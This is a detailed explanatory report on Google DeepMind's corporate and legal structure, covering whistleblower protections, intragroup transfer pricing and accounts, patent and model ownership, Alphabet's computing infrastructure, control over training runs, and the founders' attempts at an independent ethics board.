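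The most difficult problem is that a London researcher's manager at Google DeepMind may work for Google LLC rather than Google UK. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager invented performance complaints against a whistleblower, and a colleague who believed them dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that her whistleblowing counted as the employer's reason for the dismissal, because the manager was above her in the organisation's hierarchy. If a Google LLC manager did the same to a London researcher, a tribunal would have to decide whether that manager belonged to Google UK's hierarchy. It would probably look at who actually directed the researcher's work, since otherwise a group could avoid the rule by employing its managers through another company.

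### Whistleblowers in California

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, has its own whistleblower rules, which protect a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or from a loss of control over the model. The definition plainly covers someone who tests Gemini for dangerous abilities, but probably not most of the people who make the model faster or sell it, even if they come across the same evidence.

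A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role with the power to investigate or fix the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by its possible results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. A large developer must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on its investigation.

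These duties fall on the "frontier developer", the company that trains the model, while the protection covers an "employee". In a group like Alphabet, the developer and the employer might be different companies. There is no problem if Google LLC both trains Gemini and employs the safety researcher in California, but if another group company employs her, Google could argue that she isn't the developer's employee. She could reasonably reply that the definition doesn't specify whose employee she must be, and her case would be stronger if she tests models for Google LLC every day.

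For a safety researcher in London, the bigger obstacle is that she works outside California. American courts generally assume that a state's employment laws apply only to work done in that state unless the legislature indicates otherwise, so British law is a safer first resort for her than SB 53. Her colleagues in California who don't work on safety can also fall back on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. It is less useful for reporting a danger that no law yet prohibits.

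## How money and intellectual property move between the companies

DeepMind Technologies buys the researchers' work from the group companies that employ them, and sells research to other companies in the same group. With invented figures, the money moves like this:

1. Google UK pays a researcher £100.
2. Google UK sends DeepMind Technologies a bill for £100, known as a recharge.
3. DeepMind Technologies carries out research under a contract with another Alphabet company.
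4. That company pays DeepMind Technologies £110, which covers the £100 and leaves a margin of £10.
5. DeepMind Technologies pays £2.50 of the margin in British corporation tax, at 25%, and either keeps the rest or pays it to its shareholder as a dividend.

The real recharges may already include a margin for the employer, which the accounts of DeepMind Technologies wouldn't show separately.

In its 2024 accounts, DeepMind calls the service in the third step "contract research and development". It bases its revenue on "underlying financial results as agreed between parties" and includes a margin in its fees. The fee therefore seems to depend on what the research cost, so a year of failed experiments would bring in about as much as the year of AlphaFold if both cost the same. The company that orders the research bears the risk of failure and normally gets the benefit of any success.

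The accounts don't name the customers, but one tax item suggests that most are outside Britain. At the end of 2024, the tax office owed DeepMind Technologies £122 million in value added tax (VAT). British suppliers generally add 20% VAT to their bills. A company that sells research to foreign businesses usually charges them no British VAT and can reclaim the VAT it pays its suppliers. If the customers were British, DeepMind Technologies would collect VAT from them and normally owe the tax office money. The refund equals the VAT on about £608 million of purchases, which also fits with a British company supplying most of the staff.

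DeepMind Technologies holds little of its savings in its own bank account. Alphabet companies pool their cash, so another group company owes it part of those savings. In 2024, DeepMind Technologies earned £11 million in interest on loans to other group companies.

### Why the fee includes a margin

Tax rules on transfer pricing, the setting of prices that related companies charge each other, prevent Alphabet from simply paying DeepMind Technologies exactly what its research costs. The rules require related companies to calculate their taxable profits as if they had charged what independent companies would have agreed.

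If DeepMind Technologies spends £1 billion on research and an American company in the group pays it £1 billion for the work, it makes no profit and owes no British corporation tax, however valuable the work is. If the fee is £1.1 billion, the profit is £100 million and the tax is £25 million. The higher fee also reduces the American company's taxable profit, so the American tax authority has a reason to object if the margin is too high.

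An independent laboratory wouldn't work at cost year after year, because its owners would earn nothing on their investment. The rules therefore normally require some margin, but they don't set a percentage. Companies usually look for independent firms that do similar research under contract and choose a margin within the range those firms earn. Britain follows guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which allow a simplified 5% margin for routine services such as bookkeeping, but not for research.

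A small, steady margin is appropriate only if another company bears the risk of the research. Under the OECD guidelines, a customer that takes on the risk by contract must also be able to control it, for instance by deciding which projects to start and stop, and must be able to afford the losses. Hassabis and other leaders of the laboratory have worked in London. If they made the important decisions there, the British tax authority could argue that DeepMind Technologies deserves a share of the profits from Gemini, which might be worth far more than a margin on its costs. Alphabet could reply that executives in California set the budgets and that the leaders in London work for a different company. The second point is weak if DeepMind Technologies pays for those leaders' time through recharges.

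DeepMind's directors disclose that tax authorities are reviewing some earlier years. They give no amounts because they believe disclosure would seriously prejudice the company's position, and they don't say whether the reviews concern transfer pricing.

OpenAI's British subsidiary also charges its American parent its costs plus a margin. It had turnover of £293 million and a pre-tax profit of £31.7 million in 2025, according to Világgazdaság, which implies a margin of about 12% on its costs. OpenAI as a whole lost billions of dollars that year. A contract research company's profit mostly reflects the price its group chooses to pay, so it is poor evidence that an AI laboratory makes money.

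### What the 2024 accounts show

The margin on cost is the difference between turnover and administration expenses, divided by administration expenses:

- **2024:** (£1,325.4m − £1,114.3m) ÷ £1,114.3m = 18.9%
- **2023:** (£1,526.9m − £1,390.6m) ÷ £1,390.6m = 9.8%

The table starts in 2021. Most of its figures come from the company's accounts, including DeepMind's for 2022. The 2021 staff costs come from Newsio's *Alphabet's AI lab, DeepMind, cut employee costs by nearly 40% in 2022* (2023). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

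| Year | Turnover | Administration expenses | Staff and related costs | All other expenses | Margin on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £1,365m | £1,254m | £969m | £285m | 8.9% |
| 2022 | £1,081m | £1,010m | £595m | £415m | 7.0% |
| 2023 | £1,527m | £1,391m | £826m | £564m | 9.8% |
| 2024 | £1,325m | £1,114m | £1,012m | £102m | 18.9% |

The staff costs are recharges from other group companies, so they can fall without anyone leaving. The directors attributed the 39% fall in costs in 2022 to staff costs "including stock based compensation". Alphabet's share price dropped sharply that year, which may have reduced what other group companies charged for the researchers' shares. After reporting the fall, Newsio mentioned that DeepMind was closing its office in Edmonton, Canada, but DeepMind announced the closure in January 2023, so it can't explain the lower costs in 2022.

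The table shows that other expenses fell from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. The directors attribute the drop in total expenses to lower recharges from the group. Staff recharges rose by £186 million, so the recharges that fell must have been for something other than staff.

Computing is an obvious possible explanation for the fall in other expenses. In the 2019 accounts, the directors partly blamed higher costs on "technical infrastructure", according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*, so the company was paying for at least some computing then. Another group company may have stopped passing on the bill in 2024, but this is only a possibility because the accounts don't break down the other expenses. Even if the bill did fall, the researchers may not have used less computing. The only relevant item the directors disclose is academic donations and sponsorships,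 which is tiny by comparison and fell from £14.4 million to £3.9 million.

It is also unclear why the margin almost doubled. The figures don't fit the theory that the group pays a margin on staff costs but reimburses other expenses at cost, which would raise the overall margin when staff make up more of the total. If the whole margin came from staff costs, the rate on them would still have risen from 16.5% in 2023 to 20.9% in 2024. If there were one fixed rate for staff and another for everything else, the only pair that fits both years would be roughly 21.6% for staff and minus 7.5% for the rest. It would be odd for DeepMind Technologies to agree to lose money on its other expenses.

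A tax credit might explain the jump better. In 2024 Britain gave large companies a taxable credit worth 20% of their qualifying research spending. The 2024 accounts, unlike those for 2023, list this credit among the estimates that might later need a material correction. If DeepMind Technologies subtracts the credit from its expenses, its costs look lower and its margin looks higher. A credit of £93 million would explain the whole increase from the previous year's margin of 9.8%. To receive that much, the company would need £464 million of qualifying spending, less than half its staff bill.

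However, the accounts don't show where the company records the credit. It might be in "other operating income", which was empty in 2023 and only £6 million in 2024. In that case, the credit would explain almost none of the change, and the group may have agreed to pay more.

### From losses to profits

DeepMind Technologies lost £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, according to its 2019 accounts. In 2019 its turnover was £265.5 million and its administration expenses were £717 million, so turnover covered only 37% of those expenses. Loans from Google Ireland Holdings, its owner for most of that year, helped cover the difference.

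DeepMind's 2021 accounts show that its turnover tripled to £826 million in 2020, when it made its first profit, about £44 million. The profit came because other Alphabet companies had started to pay DeepMind more than its research cost, not because it had found a popular product. In the 2018 accounts, the directors mentioned "technical services to other companies" as part of the business, while in 2020 they described research and development for the group. Under the earlier arrangement, DeepMind Technologies paid for much of its research itself, presumably in the hope of earning something from it later, whereas a contract researcher gives up that hope in exchange for a dependable fee.

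*Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported that Google waived a loan to DeepMind of £1.1 billion, including interest, in 2019. DeepMind's accounts have since included a "capital contribution" of £1,114.8 million, which the 2023 accounts describe as equity from its owners that is "irrevocable, non-refundable and unconditional in all respects". This contribution is almost certainly the waived loan, because the amounts match so closely.

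The waiver didn't change Alphabet's overall wealth, because Google Ireland Holdings lost an asset equal to the debt that DeepMind Technologies no longer owed. But it helped DeepMind Technologies' outside creditors. If DeepMind Technologies had failed while it still owed the money, Google Ireland Holdings could have claimed a large share of its remaining assets.

The waiver also seems to have made the 2023 dividend possible. British companies can pay dividends only out of accumulated profits minus accumulated losses. DeepMind Technologies began 2023 with losses of £671 million on its profit and loss account, yet paid its shareholder £175 million that year. Accountants generally treat a debt that an owner cancels as a realised profit, even if the company records it on a separate line. On that basis, DeepMind Technologies had £444 million available at the start of the year (£1,115 million minus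 £671 million), so the group could take out as a dividend some of the money it had lent the company.

The old losses still reduce the company's tax bill. In 2024 it used about £117 million of them, roughly half its pre-tax profit of £231 million. This is about the maximum, because British law lets a large company set past losses against only half of its profits above £5 million. It ended the year with about £53 million of recognised losses. Unless its profits fell sharply, it probably used these up in 2025 and will pay the full 25% rate from then on, before any research credit.

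### Whether creditors could enforce Google LLC's promise

Google LLC's assurance of financial support appears in the accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The directors say this support will enable the company to meet "its obligations to all creditors as they fall due".

DeepMind Technologies was profitable in 2024 and ended the year with £556 million more in assets than in debts. But its customers, the companies that supply its workforce and the companies that owe it most of its money all belong to the Alphabet group. If Alphabet ordered its research elsewhere, the company would lose its income immediately. Its directors have to consider whether it can keep going before they prepare its accounts on the assumption that it will, and the promise of support lets them make that assumption with some confidence.

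The minimum twelve-month period of Google LLC's promise ended in July 2026, so the promise has expired unless Google LLC chose a longer period or has renewed it. Google LLC would normally make a new promise when the directors approve the next accounts.

An outside creditor probably couldn't use the assurance to sue Google LLC, because English courts have often treated such letters as statements of intention. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a bank had lent money to a subsidiary after its parent wrote that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary could meet its liabilities. The subsidiary collapsed and the bank sued the parent. The Court of Appeal held that the parent had described its policy at the time but hadn't promised to keep to it.

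Google LLC's assurance, as the directors summarise it, is stronger because it concerns what the company *will* do. But in *Carillion Construction v Hussain* (2013), a parent had written a letter much more like Google's to support its subsidiary's accounts, and the High Court held that it was not a binding contract.

Even if Google LLC's assurance is a contract, it is probably with DeepMind Technologies or its directors rather than its creditors. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a contract that is meant to benefit them, unless the parties didn't intend them to be able to. A creditor could point to the words "all creditors", and Google LLC could reply that it wrote the letter to help the directors prepare the accounts. If DeepMind Technologies became insolvent, its liquidator might have a better chance, because a liquidator can enforce the company's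 own contracts and share the proceeds among the creditors. The result would depend on the wording of the letter, which isn't in the accounts.

For now, few outsiders have much at stake. At the end of 2024, DeepMind Technologies owed its trade suppliers £8 million and other group companies £118 million. That would change if someone won a very large judgment against it. A bank or landlord that wanted real protection would ask Google LLC for a signed guarantee.

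### The intellectual property transfer of 2019

On 31 October 2019, DeepMind Technologies "distributed intellectual property assets which had a nil book value to another group undertaking", according to its accounts. This was four days before DeepMind Holdings became the company's registered controller at Companies House. The directors described the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation of the group. The word "distributed" suggests that the company gave the assets away, much like a dividend paid in property instead of cash.

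Book value is the amount at which a company records an asset in its accounts, so the assets could have had "nil book value" and still been worth something. DeepMind Technologies counts its research as an expense in the year it does the work, so an algorithm that cost £100 million to develop can have a book value of zero. If it had bought the same algorithm from another firm, it would normally have recorded the price as an asset. The tax authorities use different rules and would normally value a transfer to a related company abroad at market value.

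It is unclear what intellectual property DeepMind gave away in 2019. According to its 2018 accounts, DeepMind announced in November 2018 that it would transfer intellectual property to "a Google group company". That month, it also announced that the team behind Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients who need urgent care, would join Google. City AM also links the 2019 transfer to the health business and notes that DeepMind handed over its contracts with Britain's National Health Service. The transfer may therefore have covered little more than medical software.

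But it might have been much broader. Within a few months, DeepMind Technologies gave away intellectual property, got rid of its debt to its parent, acquired a new direct owner and began to profit from contract research. A group turning a loss-making research company into a contractor would take much the same steps, including moving the existing inventions to the company that would pay for future ones. Google was also reorganising its intellectual property more generally at the time. At the end of 2019, it stopped licensing technology from Bermuda and began licensing it from the United States.

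Patents granted later support the narrower reading. The patent database Trea lists DeepMind Technologies as the owner of American patents granted in September 2021 and August 2022 on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. If the company had given away all its inventions in 2019, its name would be less likely to appear on these patents. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a new owner may wait years to register a transfer.

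The directors didn't name the recipient in 2019. If the transfer covered only health technology, Google Health UK Limited is a plausible guess. If it was broader, the recipient was more likely an American company.

### Who owns the patents, names and models

Under the Patents Act 1977, an invention that a British employee makes in the course of her normal duties usually belongs to the company that employs her. If Google UK employs the researcher, DeepMind Technologies can own the rights only if an agreement between the two companies transfers them. The research contract then determines whether the rights pass to the customer. None of these agreements is public, but patent applications name the companies that end up holding rights.

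Recent patent applications often name two owners. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists both DeepMind Technologies and an American company called GDM Holding LLC as owners of an international application of June 2025 on a method of training AI models. One of the inventors, Olivier Bachem, worked at Google Brain before the merger, so DeepMind Technologies' rights aren't limited to the work of the old DeepMind. IPqwery also lists both companies on an application of December 2025 about dividing large models so they can run on many machines.

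"GDM" is a common abbreviation of Google DeepMind, and GDM Holding is almost certainly an Alphabet company. Delaware and several other states don't require limited liability companies to publish their owners, and the patent databases don't name GDM Holding's owner. It may be a subsidiary of Google LLC, or Alphabet may hold it through another company.

GDM Holding and DeepMind Technologies might divide the patent rights by country. International patent applications can name different applicants for different countries, so GDM Holding could own the American rights while DeepMind Technologies owns the rest. An American application that Trea lists fits this pattern because it names only GDM Holding. It covers a technique that helps AI models adapt by using memory. DeepMind researchers had described this technique in a paper by 2018, so GDM Holding seems to have acquired some of DeepMind's older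 inventions as well as new ones. But three applications are a small sample, and other arrangements could also explain the names on them.

DeepMind Technologies owns patents, although the customer normally owns the results of contract research. A patent's registered owner doesn't always get the profits from it, and Google LLC could have the right to use these patents without paying. DeepMind Technologies' accounts support this, because they describe all its turnover as payment for research and don't mention royalties. The only intangible asset on its books is £1.2 million of goodwill, the part of the price of an acquired business that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets.

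Google LLC owns the trademarks GOOGLE DEEPMIND and DEEPMIND. It applied for the American trademark GOOGLE DEEPMIND in November 2024 and registered it in August 2025, according to TrademarkDir's *GOOGLE DEEPMIND*. That trademark covers research, as well as classes and podcasts about AI. The application for DEEPMIND dates from 2018. GleanMark's *DEEPMIND Trademark* shows an assignment, normally a transfer of ownership, in March 2025, so another company may have owned DEEPMIND until then. DeepMind Technologies presumably uses "DeepMind" in its company name with Google LLC's permission.

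Patents and trademarks are easy to trace because governments publish registers of them. No public register shows who owns a model's weights or training code, which may be worth far more. Licence terms offer some evidence. Gemma is a family of smaller Google DeepMind models that anyone can download. Google's terms of use for the first Gemma models, released in 2024, define "Google" as Google LLC, so that company grants the licence, and someone who broke the terms would have to deal with it rather than with DeepMind Technologies. Google LLC must therefore either own the rights or have permission from whoever does. Later Gemma models may have different terms.

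### What Alphabet's own accounts include

Alphabet reports its results under three segments: Google Services, which includes search and YouTube; Google Cloud, which rents out computing; and Other Bets. It reports costs not assigned to a segment under "Alphabet-level activities", which had an operating loss of $10.5 billion in 2024 and about $16.8 billion in 2025.

DeepMind used to be in Alphabet's Other Bets segment. At the start of 2023, Alphabet moved it to the costs it doesn't assign to any segment, because DeepMind was working more closely with the rest of the group. It reported Google DeepMind there too after the merger. This line includes the development of general AI models, philanthropy, some finance, legal and personnel costs, certain fines and settlements, and some gains and losses from hedging Alphabet's revenue against changes in exchange rates. The total loss on the line is therefore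 not Google DeepMind's budget, though some news stories treat it that way. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate figure for the models.

The line may also leave out some of the laboratory's costs, because Alphabet assigns many AI costs to the segments that use the technology. For instance, the cost of answering a question put to Gemini through Google Search belongs with Google Services. If Google DeepMind researchers adapt a model for a product, an outsider can't tell whether Alphabet charges their time to that product's segment or leaves it at the Alphabet level. So $16.8 billion isn't a reliable upper limit on the laboratory's costs in 2025.

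The accounts of DeepMind Technologies don't show how much Google DeepMind costs Alphabet. The company's expenses in 2024 were £1,114 million (about $1.4 billion), less than a seventh of the loss on Alphabet-level activities that year. That figure need not include researchers whose employers never bill the British company, such as former Google Brain staff in California, and it may leave out most of the computing costs. It could also include some profit for other Alphabet companies, which isn't a cost to the group, if they add a margin to what they charge DeepMind Technologies.

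The two sets of accounts can't be added together either. When Alphabet combines the accounts of its companies, it removes the payments between them. The £1,325 million of turnover at DeepMind Technologies is an expense for its customers, so the two cancel out. The remaining costs are payments to people and companies outside the group, such as the researchers' wages and the electricity bill, and Alphabet reports them by segment rather than by laboratory. Calculating what Google DeepMind costs would require Alphabet's internal budgets, including the rules it uses to divide the cost of shared computers between research and products.

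## Which companies own the computers that train the models

DeepMind Technologies doesn't own any computers that could train a frontier model. According to its accounts, its physical assets had a book value of £176,000 at the end of 2024, all of it furniture and fixtures. The company had written down to zero the information technology equipment it once bought for £709,000. The only physical assets it bought in 2024 were £6,000 of furniture and fixtures.

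Computers with a book value of zero may still work, but £709,000 would have bought only roughly two or three new servers with eight of Nvidia's best AI chips in each, and a frontier model needs many thousands of chips. The company doesn't appear to lease a data centre either. Its accounting rules require it to record most leases of more than a year as assets, and its balance sheet has none. It could still buy computing as a service from another group company, which might explain the fall in its recharges in 2024.

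DeepMind Technologies' energy use also suggests that it runs no data centre. The directors report 7.4 million kWh of electricity and heating for 2024, and the only premises they mention are leased offices. They count emissions from every operation the company controls, so their figures should include any data centre it ran. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, released the same year, reports 30.84 million hours of chip time to train the largest version, on Nvidia chips that draw up to 700 watts each. At full power, the chips would use about 21.6 million kWh, excluding cooling, which is nearly three times what DeepMind Technologies used all year.

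### Alphabet's spending and how it shares the cost

The whole group had property and equipment worth $321.2 billion on 30 June 2026, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026). That includes land and offices as well as computers, but it is more than a million times the figure for DeepMind Technologies.

Most of the growth is recent. Alphabet's capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and servers, was $52.5 billion in 2024. The company forecast $91 billion to $93 billion for 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and it spent about $91 billion. It expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, a range it set in July and kept in October, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expects another significant increase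 in 2027.

Alphabet spent $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, $51.4 billion in the third quarter. It would have to spend another $63 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its range.

In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet describes its technical infrastructure as "managed centrally at a consolidated level". It charges the cost to its businesses, generally by usage, headcount or revenue, but assigns the cost of computing for its general AI models to Alphabet-level activities.

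Suppose a data centre costs $100 million a month, and Google Search uses 50% of it, Cloud customers 30% and a Gemini training run 20%. If Alphabet divides the cost by usage, it charges $50 million to Google Services, $30 million to Google Cloud and $20 million to Alphabet-level activities. If the training run used 40% the next month, the charges would change, but the same company would still own the data centre. These segment charges are also separate from the bills that group companies send each other.

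"Consolidated level" means the whole group, and Alphabet doesn't say which company in it owns the servers.

### Which companies hold the data centres

About three-quarters of Alphabet's long-lived assets, including leased property, were in the United States at the end of 2025 ($195.3 billion, compared with $66.5 billion abroad). Google LLC is probably the main owner of the computers there. This is an inference from the fact that it runs Google's largest businesses and owns patents on the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the AI chip that Google designs for itself. Owning the patents doesn't prove that it owns any particular chip.

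The evidence about land and buildings is firmer. Google often buys sites and applies for permits through companies whose names don't reveal the connection. It used Sharka LLC in Midlothian, Texas, and Hatchworks LLC in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Its data-centre companies in Belgium and Finland are Crystal Computing and Tuike Finland. In England, planning papers for Google data centres name Global Infrastructure UK Limited. One reason for hiding the connection is that a landowner who knows the buyer is Google may ask for more money. A separate company can also keep a site's debts and tax arrangements apart from the rest of the business.

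These records don't establish who owns the chips in a data centre, which could belong to a company that none of them mention. A land register names the owner of the land, an air permit names the company that may run the backup generators, and a planning application names the company that wants to build. Global Infrastructure UK Limited, for example, might own both a building and the TPUs inside it, or it might own only the building while Google LLC owns the TPUs. Its annual accounts are the best place to check, because a British company has to disclose the book value of its equipment.

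Alphabet also leases property. On 30 June 2026 it recorded $17.7 billion of operating lease assets, compared with $321.2 billion of property and equipment. The lease figure understates its future leasing because it excludes any leases for property that the landlord hasn't yet made available. In a leased data centre, the landlord typically owns the building and its power supply, and the tenant owns the servers.

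In August 2025 TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company, agreed to lease data-centre space in New York State to Fluidstack, which rents out AI computing. Google guaranteed part of Fluidstack's rent and received the right to buy TeraWulf shares. The deal gave Google a financial interest in the site but not ownership of it, and does not show that Google trains Gemini there.

### Where Google trains Gemini

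A model card is a developer's short description of how it built and tested a model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model of autumn 2026, to 13 October. Google trained the model on TPUs using its own software, JAX and ML Pathways, according to the blogger thezvi's summary of the card in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Engineers use JAX to write the mathematics of a model and Pathways to spread the work over thousands of chips. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also lists TPUs and JAX.

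Two Google engineers, Gupta and Krishnan (2025), wrote that Google uses Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, both to train the Gemini models and to answer users. Google designs these chips itself, and there is no sign that Google DeepMind rents computers from an outside cloud company to train its main models.

*Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, gives the most detailed public account of a training run. It explains how the company trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of those models. Google arranges its TPUs in large groups called SuperPods. Within a SuperPod, different chips handled different parts of the model. Each SuperPod worked on different training data, and Google's network kept the SuperPods synchronised. They were in several data centres, and a single program directed the whole run. Google kept a few blocks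 of chips in each SuperPod spare so that it could replace or repair others.

If local companies own the data centres, a run like this could use buildings owned by two or more of them. The computers that trained a single Gemini model may therefore belong to several companies.

Google doesn't say where the data centres are. The 2023 report mentions "multiple data centers" without naming any, and thezvi's summary of the Argon card gives no location. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, argued in 2024 that Google was linking neighbouring sites in Iowa and Nebraska, and others in Ohio, to train models across them. That is plausible, because chips are easier to synchronise over short distances and most of Alphabet's assets are in the United States. But it is an outsider's inference about where Google can train, and it doesn't show where any particular Gemini model was trained. Google has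 good reasons to keep the location secret, including preventing theft and sabotage, but the secrecy also makes it harder to bring a copyright claim that depends on the country of training.

### Who gets the chips

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, has the final say among executives over resources. According to Alphabet's annual report, he uses each segment's profit or loss to divide resources among the segments in a yearly plan. The development of general AI models isn't a segment and has no revenue of its own, so segment profit can't determine how much computing Google DeepMind should get. Someone has to weigh a training run that might improve every Google product against Cloud customers who will pay for the same machines now. Alphabet doesn't publish the rules for that decision or how much computing each use receives.

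Cloud customers increasingly compete for the same computers. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed an 82% rise in second-quarter Cloud revenue to strong demand for AI infrastructure and other AI products. In the third quarter, Cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion.

Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had a backlog of $519.5 billion in unfulfilled orders, nearly all for Google Cloud, and expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within 24 months. That is about $11 billion a month from existing contracts, slightly more than Cloud's total monthly revenue in the third quarter. Not all of the backlog is for AI chips, since Cloud also sells office software and ordinary storage.

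Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most awkward of these customers because its models compete directly with Gemini and Google owns part of the company. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, which it expected to provide more than a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026. Under a contract like that, Google can't simply take the chips back when its own researchers need them. Google DeepMind has no such protection, because a business unit can't hold Google to a contract. Its access to the machines depends on a budget that Pichai can cut or enlarge.

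Google DeepMind doesn't necessarily lose out when Google rents computing capacity to customers, because Alphabet can order more machines, as it has, and income from customers helps to pay for them. But chips and electricity take time to arrive, and until they do, Gemini's researchers can't use a TPU that Anthropic is using. The Alphabet-level figures include the cost of running the laboratory's machines but not the revenue Google gives up by keeping them from customers.

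Google now also sells TPU systems. The buyer gets the hardware, software, installation and support, and takes control of the machines. Alphabet's inventory, which includes phones as well as TPU systems, rose from $2.4 billion to $10 billion in the first half of 2026. Google can't switch off a chip it has sold or return it to the laboratory, as it can with a rented chip when the contract ends.

### Stopping a run, guarding the weights and finding the logs

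If a model began to show a dangerous ability during training, the people with access to the program that directs the run could stop it fastest. A company that owns one of the buildings could cut the power there, but that might interrupt only part of a run spread over several sites. The two directors of DeepMind Technologies could stop their company's work on the model. Their company neither owns nor runs the machines, so they would have to ask a company that does to switch them off.

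The security of a model's weights depends on the staff who manage the storage, passwords and encryption keys. The weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other suitable computers. A company might own every legal right in the weights and still be unable to protect them if another company's staff control access. Insiders can steal files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and the data centres that use them.

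After an accident, investigators would want logs showing when the training run began, which chips it used, what data it read and who changed the settings. In an English lawsuit, a company has to disclose relevant documents that it controls, including those it has a right to inspect or copy. In *Lonrho v Shell Petroleum* (1980), the House of Lords held that parent companies didn't have to produce documents held by their foreign subsidiaries, because they had no legal right to demand them without the subsidiaries' consent. A subsidiary has even less power over its parent's files. Someone who sued only DeepMind Technologies might therefore fail to get logs held by Google LLC, unless the research contract or the companies' usual practice gives DeepMind Technologies access to them. But some American courts will order a company to produce an affiliate's documents if it can obtain them in practice.

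## Attempts at legal independence, and who gives the orders now

DeepMind's founders tried for about seven years to stop Google from having sole control of their most important work, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. They negotiated an ethics board as a condition of the 2014 sale, and later planned a separate organisation with its own governing board. Google ended the talks about that organisation in 2021. Today the laboratory's managers answer to Sundar Pichai through an ordinary chain of command.

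Neither company has published the agreements behind these attempts. The public accounts come mostly from three journalists, Hal Hodson, Parmy Olson and Sebastian Mallaby. Hodson and Olson relied heavily on people they didn't name.

### The ethics board

Olson told the podcast Keen On America in November 2024 that Facebook had offered $800 million for DeepMind. She said the founders wanted an ethics board with some independent members, who would have legal control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it. By her account, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused, while Google offered $650 million and agreed to the board.

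On those figures, the founders gave up $150 million. But they may have had other reasons to prefer Google, including its computers and its co-founder Larry Page's interest in AGI.

The ethics board's members would have controlled only one technology, which didn't exist yet, and Google could direct everything else. Google was buying the whole company, so the board wouldn't have changed who owned DeepMind. It also wouldn't have had the power of a board of directors to approve a budget or dismiss a manager.

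Olson says the ethics board "never actually happened", but Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* describes a meeting in 2015. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. They then used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross" Hassabis, in Mallaby's words. By the end of the year both were backing a new rival, OpenAI. Olson and Mallaby could both be right if the board met once and never became a working institution.

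Choosing members was difficult because few people outside DeepMind understood its research well enough to oversee it, and some of those who did had plans of their own.

### The review agreement

In 2019, Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, backed Google's promise. His source was a person familiar with the sale, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. DeepMind and Google had signed the agreement in the year before the purchase. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI, "whenever it may be created". The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

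Whether the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal protection, as Hodson's source thought, depends on who signed it. If the only parties were Google and DeepMind Technologies, English law would have let them cancel it whenever both agreed. After the founders left DeepMind Technologies' board in January 2014, Google could choose the company's directors, so it could have arranged for both sides to agree.

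The protection would have been much stronger if the founders had signed in their own names, or if the contract had given ethics board members a right to enforce it. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the parties generally can't take away such a right once the board members have accepted it, unless the contract allows them to.

Someone would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI. Researchers disagree about the definition, and Google would have had a strong incentive to argue that its latest model did not qualify. It is unclear whether the agreement defined the term or named a person to decide.

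In October 2019, DeepMind Technologies gave intellectual property to another group company. The transfer doesn't prove that Google broke the agreement, because it may have included little more than medical software, which an agreement about AGI might not have protected. If the agreement was still in force and did cover those assets, someone with the power to object must have consented.

Google closed two other review bodies that year. It cancelled its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council after critics objected to some of the members. Later that month, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that Google was disbanding a British panel that had reviewed DeepMind's health work since 2016. An outside panel can embarrass a company by publishing criticism, but the company can abolish the panel unless a contract or a law protects it.

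### The plan for a separate organisation

When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, some of its ventures became separate companies, and DeepMind's founders learned that theirs could too. They spent years working with lawyers on a new kind of body. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *The Race for AI Supremacy*, Olson calls it a "global interest corporation" and compares it to a UN-style organisation. The founders approached Barack Obama and Al Gore about joining its board. Some of those they approached accepted, though Olson doesn't say which.

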